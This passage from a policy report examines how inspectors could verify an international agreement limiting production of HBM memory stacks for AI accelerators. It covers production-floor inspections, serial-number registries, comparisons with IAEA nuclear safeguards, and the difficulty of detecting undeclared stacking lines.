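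Inspectors on the production floor could time the bonders, count scrapped dies and compare what they saw with the company's records. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace verification technology that would take years to develop. Their main example is data centres, where inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Memory makers would object to outsiders seeing their processes, but inspectors need quantities and yields, not process temperatures or materials. In nuclear inspections, the host country's representatives may accompany inspectors to make sure they aren't spying.

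### Serial numbers for stacks

Several US–Soviet missile treaties relied on serial numbers, and the IAEA uses them to track nuclear fuel assemblies. Serial numbers make it harder to swap a regulated item for a substitute. Avellar and Grunewald propose serial-number checks for accelerators, but those numbers wouldn't show where an accelerator's memory came from.

A number printed on a stack would be hard to read once the stack was inside a package. A registry would therefore need a number stored in the stack's circuits, which inspectors could read before and after packaging. The base die would be a natural place for it. The registry would work only if JEDEC's standards or the agreement required every stack to have a unique number that the manufacturer couldn't later change.

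With such numbers, inspectors could record which stacks went into which accelerators. If they later opened a server and found a number that no declared plant had issued, they would have evidence of undeclared production. They could also make what Avellar and Grunewald call a random return request, which requires a chip's owner to send back particular units at short notice. A memory maker that had secretly sold some of its registered stacks would struggle to present the requested ones in time.

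A hidden plant could copy valid serial numbers, and inspectors would notice only if they read both the original and the copy. Serial numbers would also not help with stacks in accelerators that inspectors never saw. Without serial numbers, inspectors could still count stacks by batch but would find it harder to prove that a company had replaced one stack with another.

### Where the nuclear comparison fits

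Nuclear accounting was built for a similar problem. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for weapons, much as the same DRAM factories can make memory for phones or for accelerators. In both cases, most of the activity is legal and the owners have secrets to protect. Countries accepted nuclear inspections anyway, and the IAEA spent only about $150 million on verification in 2022, less than half a percent of the value of HBM sales in 2025.

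The IAEA inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could turn it into a weapon. Inspections of memory production could follow the same principle. A finished stack can be in an accelerator on sale about two months later, so inspectors might check finished stacks every month and wafers at the start of production less often.

Uranium and plutonium, unlike the materials in HBM, are fairly rare and emit radiation. Inspectors can wipe a cloth over a surface and find particles that show what happened in a building. An HBM stack is mostly silicon and copper, as is ordinary DRAM, so a similar test would probably not distinguish an HBM line from any other memory line.

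Accounting for memory stacks also differs from accounting for plutonium. Moving plutonium doesn't change its mass, but the number of stacks a factory gets from a wafer depends on yields that can change within months. An unexplained shortage of stacks could mean theft or just a month of low yields. Inspectors can tell which only if they count the scrap and repeat some of the company's tests.

Politically, an HBM agreement would resemble the US–Soviet missile treaties more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. China and the United States would have to inspect each other. The missile treaties that included inspections allowed 10 to 28 a year. That was enough for a limited number of large weapons at known sites, but memory makers produce millions of stacks a month, so inspectors would have to be at the larger plants almost continuously.

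### Domestic tools and undeclared plants

The lack of foreign sales records for Chinese-made bonders would matter much less if China let inspectors into its memory plants. An inspector could count the stacks coming off a Maxwell bonder as easily as those coming off a Hanmi machine, and could time either one. Low yields and hybrid bonding would matter less too, since nobody would have to calculate stack numbers from wafers or placements.

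This is a good answer for every plant that inspectors can enter, but it doesn't help with a plant they don't know about. The IAEA's original system concentrated on the nuclear sites that countries had declared, and it repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. In the early 1990s, Iraq nearly made nuclear weapons using such sites. The IAEA then introduced the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country. Baker reports no known major failure of the strengthened system, though an undiscovered violation wouldn't be in that record.

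*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the same two tasks for AI: checking that declared computing complies with the rules, and checking that no undeclared computing exists. Good records at declared plants would help much more with the first task than with the second.

To make 100,000 secret accelerators a year with eight HBM stacks in each, a Chinese company would need about 1.14 million stacks a year from an undeclared line, assuming a packaging yield of 70%. At CXMT's modelled yields, those stacks would require about 75,000 DRAM wafers a year, or 6,200 a month. That is less than 2% of the wafers CXMT is expected to process each month by the end of 2026. Two to four TC-NCF bonders could do the stacking.

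Koopmanschap and Barten judge that secret factories can't make frontier AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. The same is probably true of a complete DRAM factory. Their argument applies less well to a secret stacking line, which could fit in a much smaller building and get its dies from a DRAM factory that operates openly. Inspectors could catch this diversion of dies at the TSV machines, but only if they had access to all of a country's DRAM factories, not just the lines declared for HBM, which are a small part of CXMT's capacity.

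If the DRAM factory was secret too, the evidence would probably have to come from people. The IAEA finds suspected nuclear sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews could also test claims about chip production. Baker and colleagues agree that these methods need little new technology, but say it is unclear how well they work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A government that controlled the companies involved could also punish anyone who talked.

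Chinese tools make this search harder. Intelligence agencies watch international trade in nuclear equipment because an unusual purchase can reveal a secret programme, and foreign bonder sales could provide a similar warning. A plant equipped entirely by Chinese companies would make no foreign purchases to detect. Inspections at the toolmakers would replace some of the missing evidence, provided all the toolmakers were known.

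Even a strong tip has limited value unless inspectors are allowed to act on it. An HBM agreement would need to give them the right to visit suspected sites at short notice, including sites where no memory production had been declared. It would also need a rule for refused visits. The IAEA can report to the UN Security Council that a country has prevented it from checking, without first proving that the country is building a weapon, and it has done so after governments refused special inspections.
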